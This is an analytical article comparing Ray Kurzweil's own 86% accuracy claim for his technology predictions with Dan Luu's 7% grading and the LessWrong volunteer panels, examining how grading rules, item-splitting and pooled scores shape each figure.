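# Dan Luu's grading of Ray Kurzweil's predictions

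## Kurzweil's predictions and his own grading of them

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and author who has published dated predictions about technology since 1990. He invented the first optical scanner that could read print in any typeface, built a reading machine for the blind around it, and later became a director of engineering at Google. John Rennie, a former editor in chief of *Scientific American*, wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010) that Kurzweil's genius was "beyond dispute", but sharply criticized his forecasting.

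Most of Kurzweil's forecasts come from three books. He published *The Age of Intelligent Machines* in 1990, followed by *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999 and *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. People usually grade *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, because it describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Kurzweil writes about each year in the present tense and makes many specific predictions, including the size of computers and the way schools teach.

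Kurzweil bases his predictions on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), the report in which he graded himself, he says that the basic measures of information technology (how much computing, memory or bandwidth a given sum buys) grow exponentially and predictably, even through wars and recessions. His explanation is that engineers use the latest technology to build the next one. Any single technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then leveling off. When vacuum tubes stopped shrinking in the 1950s, the pressure to find a successor led to transistors and then integrated circuits, and the rapid growth of each continued the overall trend. For computing, he claims "doubly exponential" growth since the 1890 US census, meaning that the doubling time itself keeps getting shorter. He does not claim to foresee which company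 or technical standard will win, and he excludes products that are not information technologies, such as razors.

The law by itself yields forecasts about price and capacity. Many of the book's predictions are about other things, such as what people will wear, read or buy once computing is cheap, and those also require guesses about how people will behave.

In September 2022 the programmer and essayist Dan Luu published *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*. He had been reading forecasts for 10 to 50 years ahead, and very few of the forecasters had a track record he could check. So he graded old forecasts by well-known futurists to learn which methods had worked. He put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%, whereas Kurzweil had put it at 86%. The two men graded different sets of predictions under different rules, so their figures are not directly comparable.

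### Two counts in one year

Kurzweil began grading his own predictions in reply to a blogger. In January 2010, Michael Anissimov listed seven predictions for 2009 that looked wrong to him on his blog, *Accelerating Future*. According to Rennie in IEEE Spectrum, Kurzweil answered that the book had made 108 predictions and that seven were not a fair sample. He gave totals for all 108 and promised an analysis of each one, which became *How My Predictions Are Faring*. It is dated October 2010, but one copy mentions a Samsung announcement from that December, so Kurzweil must have kept revising it. By then he was counting 147 predictions.

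| Kurzweil's grade | January 2010 | October 2010 report |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 89 (82.4%) | 115 (78.2%) |
| Essentially correct | 13 (12.0%) | 12 (8.2%) |
| Partially correct | 3 (2.8%) | 17 (11.6%) |
| Wrong | 3 (2.8%) | 3 (2.0%) |
| Total | 108 | 147 |

Kurzweil thought two of the three failures in the January column were about ten years off. He called the third "just wrong" and added that he had meant it tongue in cheek.

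Both headline figures add the top two rows. The total was 102 of 108 in January, or 94.4%, and 127 of 147 in the report, or 86.4%, which Kurzweil rounds to 86%. Partially correct predictions do not count towards either figure. If a reader gives no credit for late predictions, and so excludes the "essentially correct" group, but accepts Kurzweil's other grades, the report's figure falls to 115 of 147, or 78%. Lateness therefore does not explain most of the gap between Kurzweil's 86% and Luu's 7%.

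### Credit for late predictions

Kurzweil's meaning of "essentially correct" changed slightly over time. In January 2010 it covered predictions that would come true within a few years. In the report, he applied it to twelve predictions that he expected to come true within a year or two. In a March 2012 reply to a critic, which 33rd Square's *Ray Kurzweil Defends His Predictions* (2012) quotes at length, he used it to mean a prediction that "came true in 2010 or 2011".

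The change of tense matters because Kurzweil gave himself credit in the report for some things that had not happened yet. He had predicted that by 2009 supercomputers would match the hardware capacity of the human brain, which he estimates at 20 petaflops, or 20 million billion calculations per second. IBM's RoadRunner, which he cites as already running, could do a little more than one petaflop. He graded the prediction essentially correct because IBM was building a 20-petaflop machine called Sequoia. IBM expected Sequoia to begin operation in 2012, outside the window Kurzweil later gave.

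Kurzweil justifies the category by saying that the book's predictions were for decades, not single years, so being a year or two late is within the precision he claimed. He adds that his critics said his predictions were off by decades or centuries, or would never come true, and never that they were just a few years early.

He illustrates the point with a $20,000 bet he made with the computing pioneer Mitch Kapor in 2002 over whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. To pass, a computer must converse well enough to be taken for a human. In a film that Kurzweil made, an artificial character named Ramona fails the test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. Kurzweil grants that Kapor would win the bet in that case, but thinks his own vision of the future would still be "essentially correct".

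That is a reasonable way to decide which of two people had the better picture of the future, but it fits poorly with the stated purpose of Kurzweil's method. He writes in the report that he took up forecasting because most inventions fail on timing, and he told Fortune (2017) that many futurists lack "a really good methodology for predicting when things will happen". If timing is the special skill, two years is a substantial error on a forecast made about eleven years ahead. Rennie made the same point about business, arguing that anyone who had launched a product expecting self-driving cars or widespread live speech translation could by now be in trouble.

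### What Kurzweil accepted as correct

The 115 predictions that Kurzweil called correct outright contribute more to his total than the twelve late ones. Each entry in the report has a prediction, a grade and a discussion, usually with sales figures, press cuttings or product photographs. Of the 26 entries in the chapter on computers, Kurzweil grades 19 correct, three essentially correct, four partially correct and none wrong.

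Some of the 19 are hard to dispute. Notebook computers got much thinner and lighter, and nearly all had wireless networking. Others depend on a generous reading. Kurzweil marks "Most portable computers do not have keyboards" as correct by counting music players, cameras and phones as portable computers. He has a fair argument, since the book goes on to describe devices that make phone calls and give directions. His grade is harder to defend for the prediction that computers would routinely include cameras and reliably recognise their owners' faces. He marks it correct while noting in the same entry that such recognition is available "even if not widely used yet".

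Kurzweil's oddest grade is the "Correct" he gives his prediction that people would harvest idle computers over the internet to make virtual supercomputers with the capacity of a human brain. His main example is Folding@home, a volunteer project for simulating proteins, which ran at 3.874 petaflops. He calls that almost a quarter of the brain's capacity, but it is closer to a fifth by his own figure of 20 petaflops. He also cites an analyst's guess that Google had 20 to 100 petaflops, but Google's servers are not other people's idle machines. The entry just before it, on ordinary supercomputers and the same 20 petaflops, got only "Essentially correct".

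Kurzweil did not grade every prediction leniently. He marked his prediction about self-driving cars wrong, and in 2012 he stood by that grade because the technology was still experimental, even though Google's cars had driven more than 200,000 miles by then.

The percentage of correct predictions also doesn't account for how difficult each one was. Kurzweil marks as correct his predictions that there would be "increasing interest" in neural networks and similar methods, and that research on reverse-engineering the brain "has been initiated". Each adds as much to the score as his prediction that a thousand-dollar computer would perform a trillion calculations per second, which he also marks correct, based on the peak speeds of graphics cards.

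### From 108 predictions to 147

Between January and October 2010, Kurzweil changed how he divided the text of his predictions for 2009 but added no new ones. In one sentence of the book, he predicted that people would mainly use portable computers and that these would be much lighter and thinner than the notebooks of ten years earlier. In his report, he split that sentence into items 1 and 2 and marked both correct. In the book's next sentence, he predicted that personal computers would come in many sizes and shapes and would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. He kept these two claims together as item 3, which he also marked correct. Rennie commented that nobody would have objected if the sentence had stopped at the sizes and shapes.

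The way a grader divides a forecast into separate predictions can change its score. Suppose a forecaster makes ten predictions and eight come true, for a score of 80%. If the grader splits four of the true ones in two, the score rises to 12 out of 14, or 86%. If the grader splits the two false ones instead, it falls to 8 out of 12, or 67%. Compound predictions are even more awkward. If half of a sentence came true and half did not, a strict grader who leaves it whole records one failure, while a grader who splits it records one failure and one success.

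In this case, Kurzweil's score fell under the finer division, from 94.4% to 86.4%. The main change was in the partially correct group, which grew from 3 to 17. Splitting sentences may have exposed weak predictions that had been graded together with strong ones, or he may have graded more severely the second time. The January totals came without a list of items, so it is impossible to tell.

### Early critics and Kurzweil's replies

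Kurzweil usually answers critics by saying that they pick out his failures. He had already made this argument in a reply, hosted by the Foresight Institute, to Daniel Lyons of *Newsweek*, who had called some of the predictions for 2009, including the 20-petaflop supercomputer, "wildly, laughably wrong". In the report, Kurzweil describes a commentator who listed three accurate predictions and five false ones, leaving out nearly all of the 127 successes. His objection is sound as far as percentages go, since five failures chosen because they were failures cannot show how common failure is. But a handful of failures is enough to check whether the grader's standard is fair.

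In his IEEE Spectrum article, Rennie mainly attacks the standard. At a conference in 2005, Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010 because they would be small enough to vanish into clothing and surroundings. That did not literally happen. If he meant only that phones and other small devices would do the work of computers, he was predicting almost nothing, because this had already happened by 2005. BlackBerry and Treo phones had been on sale since 2002.

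Rennie also thought that Kurzweil switched between readings of his predictions as it suited him. Kurzweil complained of "myopic" interpretations of his words, yet he defended a prediction about displays in eyeglasses by pointing out that he had never said they would be common. The book did say that three-dimensional chips would be "commonly used", and Kurzweil insisted that they were. Rennie called them a niche product and cited a market survey that put them at about 6% of the non-memory semiconductor market by 2015. Kurzweil quotes a similar 6% forecast in his own report, where he grades the prediction "Correct". He objected to Rennie's article, especially to the word "foolproof". An editor had inserted that word, and the magazine published a note of regret.

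Alex Knapp of *Forbes* reviewed twelve of the predictions in March 2012 and found most of them inaccurate. *The New Atlantis* reproduced his assessment of one, Kurzweil's forecast that advances in computing would bring continued economic expansion. Knapp judged it "Wrong in every way," citing the bursting of the technology bubble soon after the book came out and the stagnation that followed.

Kurzweil replied the next day, and Knapp published the reply in full. Knapp had called Kurzweil's prediction that most text would come from dictation software "not even close". Kurzweil, who had graded it partially correct, pointed to all the people dictating messages to their phones. That shows dictation was popular, but the prediction was about most text, and Kurzweil concedes in his own report on his predictions that dictation had not reached a majority. In the reply, he also referred Knapp's readers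 to that report, calling it "detailed and carefully researched". The New Atlantis complained that he did not mention having written it, though he later calls it "my report" in the same reply.

### How the 86% figure spread

Peter Diamandis, who founded the XPRIZE competitions and set up Singularity University with Kurzweil, brought the figure to a far larger public. In an article that Luu quotes, Diamandis wrote that of the 147 predictions Kurzweil had made "since the 1990's", 115 had proved correct and another 12 essentially correct, for "a stunning 86% accuracy rate". These counts are Kurzweil's, but they cover only one book's predictions for a single year, and the passage doesn't indicate that Kurzweil did the grading.

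Other writers vary in how clearly they attribute the 86% figure to Kurzweil. Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims the singularity will happen by 2045* (2017) reports it as his claim. The Irish Times' *Nanobots will live in our brains in the 2030s, says Google boss* says his record "has been rated 86 per cent accurate" without saying who rated it. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) presents the figure as Kurzweil's own estimate and adds that some independent estimates are much lower.

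Diamandis was still using the figure in early 2026, in the Metatrends newsletter *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future (with 86% Accuracy)*. There he does trace it to Kurzweil's 2010 report, but the first successes he lists beneath it are the collapse of the Soviet Union, the defeat of the world chess champion and the growth of the internet. All three come from *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, whose predictions Kurzweil reviews separately and does not include in the 147.

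The earlier article had a similar mismatch. Luu says Diamandis cited a list of Kurzweil's predictions on Wikipedia, a much shorter summary than the report behind the 86%. Luu retrieved and graded the list as it stood when the article came out.

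## How Luu graded the predictions

The archived list has 67 entries, most of them a sentence or two long. Wikipedia's editors had sorted them by date: one for 1985, nine for the "early 2000s" or "early 21st century", 15 for 2009, one for 2010 and 41 for 2019. Luu graded the entries by himself and published his verdict on each one in an appendix. He rated 59 entries and found four correct, or 6.8%, which he rounds to 7%.

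He also gives a second count for readers who think some of the entries he excluded should count. This adds three predictions, all correct, and brings the score to 7 of 62, or 11.3%. Both this figure and the 7% in his summary are far below 86%. He isn't consistent about which count is the main one, because his summary uses the first, but a later passage mentions "the 7 that were scored as correct", which fits only the second.

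### The rules

Luu's basic rule is to grade a prediction as written. He doesn't set out the details in one place, so a reader has to piece them together from his verdicts and his remarks about other forecasters.

Luu's harshest rule is that a prediction joining two claims with "and" fails if either claim fails. For example, Kurzweil predicted that massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms would be in wide use in 2019. Neural networks were in wide use by then, including in speech recognition and machine translation, but genetic algorithms, which search for solutions by imitating mutation and selection, were used far less widely. Luu graded the prediction "No", with a note pointing to the "and".

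Luu also counts predictions as wrong if they nearly came true or came true late. He marks "All students have access to computers" as false for 2019 and adds that it was true in some places. He says that intelligent answering machines definitely did not screen telephone calls in 2010, though he thinks one could argue that they did by 2022. He had to set his own deadline for the "early 2000s" predictions, and took them to be due well before 2010 because Wikipedia's editors had noted that Kurzweil's chronology puts them before that year. He sees some value in scoring near misses and vague predictions, but considers it a different exercise whose scores aren't directly comparable with his.

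Luu doesn't count a statement that something "may" happen as a prediction, because the statement is true whether or not the thing happens. He explains this when discussing the physicist Michio Kaku, whose book *Visions* has many such statements. The rule matters less for Kurzweil's forecasts, which are written in the present tense and without hedging.

Luu also doesn't grade predictions he finds too vague or badly defined. He marks the entry that says research has begun on reverse-engineering the brain "Undefined", since one could easily argue it either way. He does the same with three entries about computing power, because he considers raw operations per second a nearly meaningless measure. Here the rule removes two predictions for 2009 that Kurzweil had counted among his successes, though it doesn't always hurt him.

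Luu counts a prediction as correct only if the technology is as widespread as the wording implies. Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 computers would be "embedded everywhere in the environment", including inside furniture, jewelry, walls and clothing. Luu grants that small computers exist but says they aren't in common household items on that scale. Similarly, he takes the prediction that people would talk and gesture to their computers "instead of" using keyboards to mean that keyboards would disappear, which they haven't.

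Rennie had complained in IEEE Spectrum that most of Kurzweil's predictions have so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable". Luu could grade most of them, but only because he disregarded the loopholes.

### Kurzweil's defences and Luu's verdicts

In his 2010 report, Kurzweil defended several predictions that Luu later marked wrong. Luu doesn't answer those defences one by one. They also worked from different wording, since Kurzweil quoted his book and Luu graded Wikipedia's summary.

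| Subject | Wording in Kurzweil's report | Wording in the Wikipedia list | Kurzweil | Luu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating telephones | "commonly used for many language pairs" in 2009 | let people speak to each other in different languages, "early 2000s" | Essentially correct | No |
| Displays in eyeglasses | "also used"; a tiny laser draws the image on the retina | "used" for augmented reality | Correct | No |
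| Very small computers | high-resolution displays, from rings and pins up to a thin book | "the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books" | Essentially correct | No |
| Cables | "disappearing"; components communicate wirelessly | "disappearing"; peripherals communicate wirelessly | Correct | No |

The disagreement over translating telephones is partly about facts. Kurzweil cites translation software that IBM delivered to the US military in 2006 and Jibbigo, a Spanish-English iPhone app released in October 2009 that later became the top iPhone app in Japan within days of its launch there. Luu says the technology was basically hopeless in 2010 and that even in 2022 it was good for little more than helping a tourist get around. The launches and app rankings Kurzweil cites show demand for such a product, but not how well it translated. Kurzweil's own wording is also a problem, since Jibbigo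 handled only one pair of languages at the end of 2009 and he concedes that one could argue about how "common" such translation was.

Elsewhere in the report, Kurzweil uses the same app to support a separate prediction, that listening machines would translate speech in real time and that hearing people would commonly use them. He says this refers to a translating telephone and grades the prediction "Correct" outright, so he gave two different grades on much the same evidence.

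Luu and Kurzweil agree that a small number of people were using eyeglass displays, but disagree about whether that was enough to make the prediction correct. Luu calls it "nonsensical" to count such limited use as a success, because pilots already had head-mounted displays in 1999. Kurzweil had already told earlier critics that he never said the displays would be common. Kurzweil has the better case on the wording alone. Luu's question, whether anything had changed since the prediction, is sensible but goes beyond grading the prediction as written.

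However, the book's full description is harder to satisfy than Wikipedia's summary, because it requires glasses that leave the normal surroundings visible while a laser projects an image onto the retina. Some of Kurzweil's examples don't clearly fit. He says one pair, made by Vuzix, shows the wearer a virtual 67-inch screen, and NEC's laser glasses were not due on sale until late 2010. His best evidence is the retinal displays that some US Army units were using.

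Kurzweil's report mentions computers worn as jewellery in two items, one on computers embedded in clothing and jewellery, which he marked correct, and one on sizes. The Wikipedia list has no 2009 entry that matches the first item, and its closest entry is the one about sizes. For clothing and jewellery, Kurzweil cites iPods worn on blouses, running shoes with a microprocessor in the sole, and a line of jackets with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets. The dispute here is about wording, since a jacket with a computer in its pocket does not have a computer embedded in it. None of his examples is a ring or an earring, though the prediction names both. On sizes, Luu accepts only the book-sized computers and fails the entry because it is an "and", meaning that every part must be true. That is strict about credit cards, since the iPod nano was not much bigger than one, but without ring-sized computers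 the prediction fails under most readings.

Kurzweil defends his prediction about cables by pointing out that he said they "are disappearing", not that they had fully disappeared. Luu replies, in effect, that they hadn't come close to disappearing even by 2022. Kurzweil is right about the verb tense, but the next sentence of his prediction describes wireless communication between components as normal practice, and his evidence shows only that it was becoming more common.

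Luu overlooks evidence in Kurzweil's report for one prediction. It said that early in the century, blind people would navigate and read text using machines that visually recognise their surroundings. Luu says this was not true in 2010 and that deep learning later made some of it possible. But in 2008 one of Kurzweil's companies had released the K-NFB Reader Mobile, a phone that reads books, signs and displays aloud. The phone also helped with navigation, but it used GPS rather than visual recognition. The reading half of the prediction had therefore come true on time, but the entry still fails under Luu's rule about "and".

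### Safe hits and bold misses

Some of Kurzweil's defenders argue that a forecaster who makes bold predictions deserves leniency. Someone who foresees a series of huge changes but is ten years early on each would lose every bet and still have taught people something. Luu partly accepts this, saying that 7% accuracy might not be bad if all of Kurzweil's predictions were as bold as unbounded life expectancy by 2011.

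Luu objects that the predictions that came true were dull. One was that economic growth would continue to 2019 without a global collapse, which is a safe bet against people who forecast ruin. Another was that cochlear implants, electronic devices that restore some hearing, would be widely used by 2019. Luu found that the rate of implants had risen slowly and steadily since Kurzweil wrote, so the prediction only required that rise to continue. He thinks it was arguably already true in 1999. He also counts as correct the prediction that translating machines would be of "much higher quality" in 2019, but calls it basically meaningless. None of these predictions depended on accelerating growth to come true.

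Luu gives extra credit for wild predictions only if they succeed. In his made-up example, one forecaster makes 40 boring predictions and gets seven right. Another makes 40 boring predictions and 22 wild ones, and also gets seven right, all of them boring. Luu would give the second forecaster no extra credit. He says he never sorted Kurzweil's failures into boring and wild, but he didn't need to, because he found no wild predictions that succeeded.

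Rennie had made a similar complaint in IEEE Spectrum, writing that Kurzweil's clearest and most successful predictions "often lack originality or profundity". But a forecast is easier to call safe after it has come true. Knapp had judged Kurzweil's comparable forecast of economic expansion up to 2009 to be completely wrong, so it can't have looked safe to everyone. Luu's rules also make bold predictions less likely to count as hits, because a strict reading treats every late one as a miss. His opponents argue that Kurzweil's bold predictions do come true, but late.

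### How far the 7% depends on Luu's choices

Luu was the only grader, so nobody checked his verdicts for consistency, and they aren't always consistent. Two of the inconsistencies favour Kurzweil. Luu rejects the eyeglass displays because a few users aren't enough, but gives a hesitant "Yes?" to special glasses for deaf people, partly because at least some people used them. He also passes the entry on translating machines, even though its second half predicts that people will routinely use them in conversation, which is hard to reconcile with his low opinion of translating telephones.

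Others go against Kurzweil. One prediction is that computers will be "inside of some humans" by 2019, as implants used mostly by disabled people. Luu says no, at least not at the ubiquity Kurzweil's vision implies, although "some humans" doesn't imply ubiquity. He says the entry on computers making their own art and music may be "technically true" but isn't close "in spirit". He also uses Kurzweil's wider picture of the future to reject two entries about simulated retailers and virtual personalities. If a more literal grader reversed these four verdicts and the one on eyeglasses, the score would be 9 of 59, or 15%.

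Luu left three entries unchecked, two about nanotechnology and one about prototype flying vehicles. He explains that the accuracy rate was already so low that the answers didn't matter. A grader shouldn't choose which facts to check based on the running total, but the effect here is small. If all three were correct, along with the four he marked "Undefined", Kurzweil would have 11 of 66, or 17%. Adding the five reversals would bring him to 16 of 66, or 24%.

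The rule about "and" could matter much more. If each of the 55 failures contained one true claim and one false one, which is a very generous assumption, and a grader scored the claims separately, the score would be 59 of 114, or 52%. To reach 86% without splitting any entries, Kurzweil would need 51 hits among the 59, so Luu would have to be wrong about 47 of the 55 entries he marked as failures.

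The choice of list could also change the figure considerably. Luu had a fair reason to grade the list Diamandis had cited, but the 86% covers only predictions for 2009, and only 15 of the list's 67 entries are for that year. Most of the rest are for 2019, twenty years after the book came out, and Kurzweil didn't grade them in his 2010 report.

Even for 2009, the list is an unflattering selection of Kurzweil's predictions. Thirteen of the 15 entries are fairly close to predictions in his report, where he grades eight of them correct, one essentially correct, three partially correct and one wrong. That gives him 9 of 13, or 69%, compared with 86% on the full set. Wikipedia's editors had left out some of his clearest successes, such as his predictions that telephones would be mainly wireless and that music and films would be distributed as data files without a physical object. The sample is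 small, but it suggests that selection explains some of the gap between his score and Luu's. It doesn't explain most of it, because the two men still disagree completely about the predictions in the table above, all of which are on the list.

The summaries can also change what Kurzweil predicted. In the book he wrote that "the majority of reading is done on displays", which is arguable for 2009 if reading includes email and web pages. The nearest entry on the list is that most books will be read on screens, which is much harder to defend. The summary of the eyeglasses prediction, however, leaves out the laser, which makes the prediction easier to defend.

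Luu expects that grading all of Kurzweil's predictions would change the rate somewhat. He notes that the list omits some failed predictions, including that life expectancy would be over 100 by 2019, and at least one correct one, that a computer would beat the best human chess player by 2000. Kurzweil gives his deadline as 1998, but the prediction was correct either way, since IBM's Deep Blue won in 1997. Luu still finds it "extremely implausible" that the rate would reach 86%, because the world as a whole looks so little like the one Kurzweil described.

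That argument works better for the 2019 predictions, which included household robots and convincing virtual touch, than for the 147 predictions about 2009, many of which were modest. A strict grader would probably arrive at a figure well above 7% for those 147, but also well below 86%, because Kurzweil graded many of them "Correct" on the basis of products that few people used.

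## What the LessWrong volunteer panels found

Kurzweil and Luu each graded alone, but Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the University of Oxford, wanted more than one opinion. He first graded a random ten of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 himself, and judged five true to some extent, four false to some extent and one unclassifiable. Because many of the grades were matters of judgement, he then asked for volunteers on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. He published their results as *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), and in 2020 he recruited a second panel to grade the predictions for 2019.

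The first panel is the closest thing to a direct check on Kurzweil's 86% figure, because its volunteers graded the same book's predictions for the same year. The two sets of predictions don't match exactly, because Armstrong divided the text into 172 statements and Kurzweil divided it into 147. The second panel graded predictions that Kurzweil's 2010 report didn't cover.

### The panel on 2009

Eighteen people from LessWrong and a Reddit futurology forum volunteered, and nine of them sent in grades. Armstrong explains in the methods post for *Assessing Kurzweil* that he gave each volunteer the statements in a different random order and asked them to work down the list. The nine graded between 10 and 172 statements each, and 531 in total, on a five-point scale: 1 for true, 2 for weakly true, 3 for "cannot decide", 4 for weakly false and 5 for false.

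The instructions were lenient about dates and fairly strict about wording. Raters could accept a prediction that came true as late as 2011, because Armstrong suspected that Kurzweil had forced many of his ideas into a ten-year format. But they had to interpret words such as "routinely" as a reader in 1999 would have, without giving Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt. Armstrong's test was whether someone who believed the prediction in 1999 could have profited from it. For example, "Two mighty towers will fall" looks in hindsight like a forecast of the attacks of September 11, 2001, but nobody could have known from it what to expect.

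Raters also had to ignore how trivial a prediction was, so "Computers will get faster" would count as true. They had to grade each statement separately from its neighbours, which is nearly the opposite of Luu's rule about "and". For example, Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer reported in the comments that they had marked the first statement false and the second true, though the second has almost no content without the first. Luu would presumably have graded the two together as one failure.

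Armstrong pooled all 531 grades and found that 42% were "true" or "weakly true", 46% were "false" or "weakly false", and 12% were "cannot decide". Some volunteers had graded far more statements than others, so he also calculated each person's percentages and averaged them, which barely changed the result.

Armstrong's volunteers also allowed two extra years, so lateness can't explain the difference between this 42% and Kurzweil's 86%. They also gave credit for "weakly true" statements. The difference must come mostly from how the graders read the words, what they knew about the technology of the time, and how they divided the text.

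Kurzweil's best reply would be that the volunteers got their facts wrong. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* raised this possibility and suggested showing the volunteers Kurzweil's arguments to see how many grades they would change. This would have been useful, because Luu overlooked a phone that could read text aloud to blind people. Another reader asked for the volunteers' reasons so that he could compare them with Kurzweil's. Armstrong replied that only about a quarter of the grades came with comments, and that the volunteers hadn't written them for publication.

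A separate group of volunteers graded the predictions more harshly. Malo Bourgon set up the same task on Youtopia, a site where volunteers earned points for good works. Of the grades given there, 30% were "true" or "weakly true" and 57% were "false" or "weakly false". These volunteers could choose which statements to grade, and together they covered 171 of the 172 and added second opinions on 33. Armstrong doesn't explain why they were less favourable. One possible reason is that their instructions didn't tell them to ignore neighbouring statements, so they may have marked down some statements because the context was wrong. There also seem to have been only about five of them, so one or two severe graders could account for much of the difference.

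Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". He argued that even 30% was much better than chance. When a reader asked how he had calculated chance, he said it was a subjective impression and that there was no decent way to establish a base rate. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) calls the predictions "surprisingly good" based on the volunteers' grades. That judgment has the same difficulty, because it depends on how accurate one expected the predictions to be.

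Readers proposed a baseline in which non-experts would say which of a forecaster's predictions they believe, and the results would be compared ten years later. One remembered doing roughly this in high school, marking in the margins of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* whether each prediction seemed right. Another pointed out that the comparison would be unfair because thinking of a prediction is often harder than judging someone else's.

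### The panel on 2019

The second panel was much larger. Armstrong divided the predictions for 2019 into 105 statements, and 34 of the 46 people who signed up returned their grades. Twenty-four of them graded every statement. The panel gave 3,078 grades in total, about 86% of the number possible if all 34 had graded everything. Armstrong used the same scale as before but allowed no grace period. He also told raters to ignore the pandemic, which had just moved meetings and classes online. Kurzweil had predicted that change, but its cause had nothing to do with Kurzweil's method.

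About 12% of the grades were "true", 12% "weakly true", 10% "cannot decide" and 15% "weakly false". Just over half were "false". Armstrong had thought the roughly even split for 2009 was pretty good for ten-year forecasts, but he called these results considerably worse.

The raters were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they called false. One was that telephone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected through displays worn on the eyes. Another was that an all-enveloping tactile environment would be widely available and fully convincing. The other three also depended on people being able to simulate physical presence, so Kurzweil got at least five statements wrong through one large mistake about virtual reality. A commenter on the first panel had warned that if someone turns one idea about computer speed into a thousand predictions, nearly all of them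 will succeed or fail together.

The best-scoring statement, with a mean of 1.3, was that the human underclass would continue to be an issue. Armstrong defended it by arguing that many people in 1999 expected utopian changes. He was more impressed by the runner-up, which had a mean of 1.4. In it, Kurzweil predicted that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did, and that privacy would remain a major political issue.

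The panel is also relevant to the defence that Kurzweil is right but early. Armstrong suggested grading the 2019 predictions again in 2029, in case Kurzweil was a decade too optimistic, and in 2039, in case everything takes twice as long as he expects. A higher score in either year would be weak evidence for him, because most of the predictions are about technologies that won't disappear once they exist, so the score should rise under almost any theory of progress. Most of the failed predictions would have to come true around 2029 to support the claim that he is about ten years early.

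### What pooled grades can show

Luu's main objection to the second panel is that people misread its percentages. If 12% of the grades are "true", that doesn't mean 12% of the predictions came true.

Suppose ten people grade the same ten predictions, and 20 of their 100 grades are "true". The pooled figure is 20% whether all ten people agreed that the same two predictions came true or each prediction got a "true" from only two people. In the second case, a majority vote would find no true predictions.

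Missing grades make the problem worse. Suppose only one of the ten predictions came true and all ten people graded it, but only one person graded each of the nine failures. Then 10 of the 19 grades (53%) would be "true", even though only 10% of the predictions came true.

Luu averaged the grades for each prediction and found that only three of the 105 (about 3%) rounded to "true". Armstrong had publicly released the anonymised grades and later posted *Kurzweil's predictions' individual scores*, a table with the mean and spread for each statement. Luu complains that few of the people who discussed the results had looked at the data.

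Luu is right about what the percentages mean, but rounding the mean is a strict test. If 29 of 34 raters call a prediction true and the other five call it false, the mean is about 1.6, which rounds to "weakly true". Rounding makes "false" just as hard to reach. By Luu's count, only 32 predictions (30%) round to "false", even though more than half the grades were "false". The other 70 fall between "true" and "false". Luu arrives at an accuracy of 3% by counting every prediction that doesn't round to "true" as a failure.

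A LessWrong member replied to Luu on September 14, 2022 and recounted the grades in several ways.

| Rule for counting a prediction as true | Predictions out of 105 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mean grade below 1.5 | 3 | 2.9% |
| Median grade is "true" | 6 | 5.7% |
| Mean grade below 2 | 8 | 7.6% |
| "True" is the commonest grade | 14 | 13.3% |

The reply confirms Luu's figure of three and shows how much it depends on his choice of rule. It also tests his complaint that raters skipped arbitrary questions, which he says makes the totals meaningless. When the LessWrong member removed nine raters with substantial gaps, all four counts stayed the same. Armstrong had found earlier that leaving out the four people who had skipped around did not change his percentages, to two significant figures. The gaps could have distorted the results but apparently didn't, and the 12% that Luu calls nonsensical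 falls within the range of the better methods. No method shows Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 to be accurate.

The replier also disputed Luu's claim that any grade other than "true" amounts to "false", partly because a prediction that comes true a year late is wrong in a different way from one that never comes true. A middling grade may also result more from a prediction's wording than from what happened. One statement called cochlear implants "very effective" and "widely used". Its most common grade was "true", but its mean was about 2.5 because many raters gave it a 4 or a 5. Two people who agree on every fact about the implants could still grade it differently, if one takes "widely used" to mean that hospitals in many countries offer them and the other takes it to mean that most deaf people have one. The first would say "true" and the second "false", and averaging their grades gives "cannot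 decide", which may be neither person's opinion.

Luu also doubts that LessWrong readers are worth polling. He says that popular comments on forums like LessWrong are often obviously wrong, and links to a comment about why so few cars have six doors as an example. That comment had five upvotes and may well have been right, so it is poor evidence against the 34 volunteers, many of whom put their names to the exercise. His better point is that nobody checked the volunteers' grades.

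### Luu's account of the first panel

Luu thinks the first panel's data are even worse. He counts eight raters and 506 grades, but Armstrong reports nine and 531. Luu may have missed one volunteer who gave 25 grades. The discrepancy hardly matters, because either total comes to about three grades per statement, and Luu is right that this is little data.

Luu also says that Armstrong graded every prediction. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong thanks a volunteer, Olivia Schaefer, for doing that, and the only grading of his own that he describes is an earlier trial with ten predictions. Luu suggests that anyone who wants a simple answer should use Armstrong's grades and discard the rest, but the grades he means are probably Schaefer's.

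Luu's third mistake is more important. He says the results are much noisier because people picked predictions arbitrarily, but Armstrong had randomised the order of the statements for each volunteer. Armstrong found only three departures from that order in 531 grades, all apparently accidental. A volunteer who stopped after 40 statements had therefore graded a random sample of the 172. If volunteers had chosen whatever caught their eye, the totals might well have been biased towards easy or memorable statements. The first panel had a system for deciding who graded what, which Luu says would have made pooled grades good for something.

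The 42% is still an estimate of how often a volunteer like these nine would call one of the statements at least weakly true, not a percentage of predictions. The Youtopia figure of 30% is closer to a percentage of predictions, because that group graded nearly every statement once and only 33 of them twice. However, the grade for most statements is just one person's opinion.

### "Mediocre" or "fine"

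Luu's criticism of the panels mostly targets Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Karnofsky used both panels to place Kurzweil's record between "mediocre" and "fine". He called the predictions too aggressive overall, "but with some notable hits".

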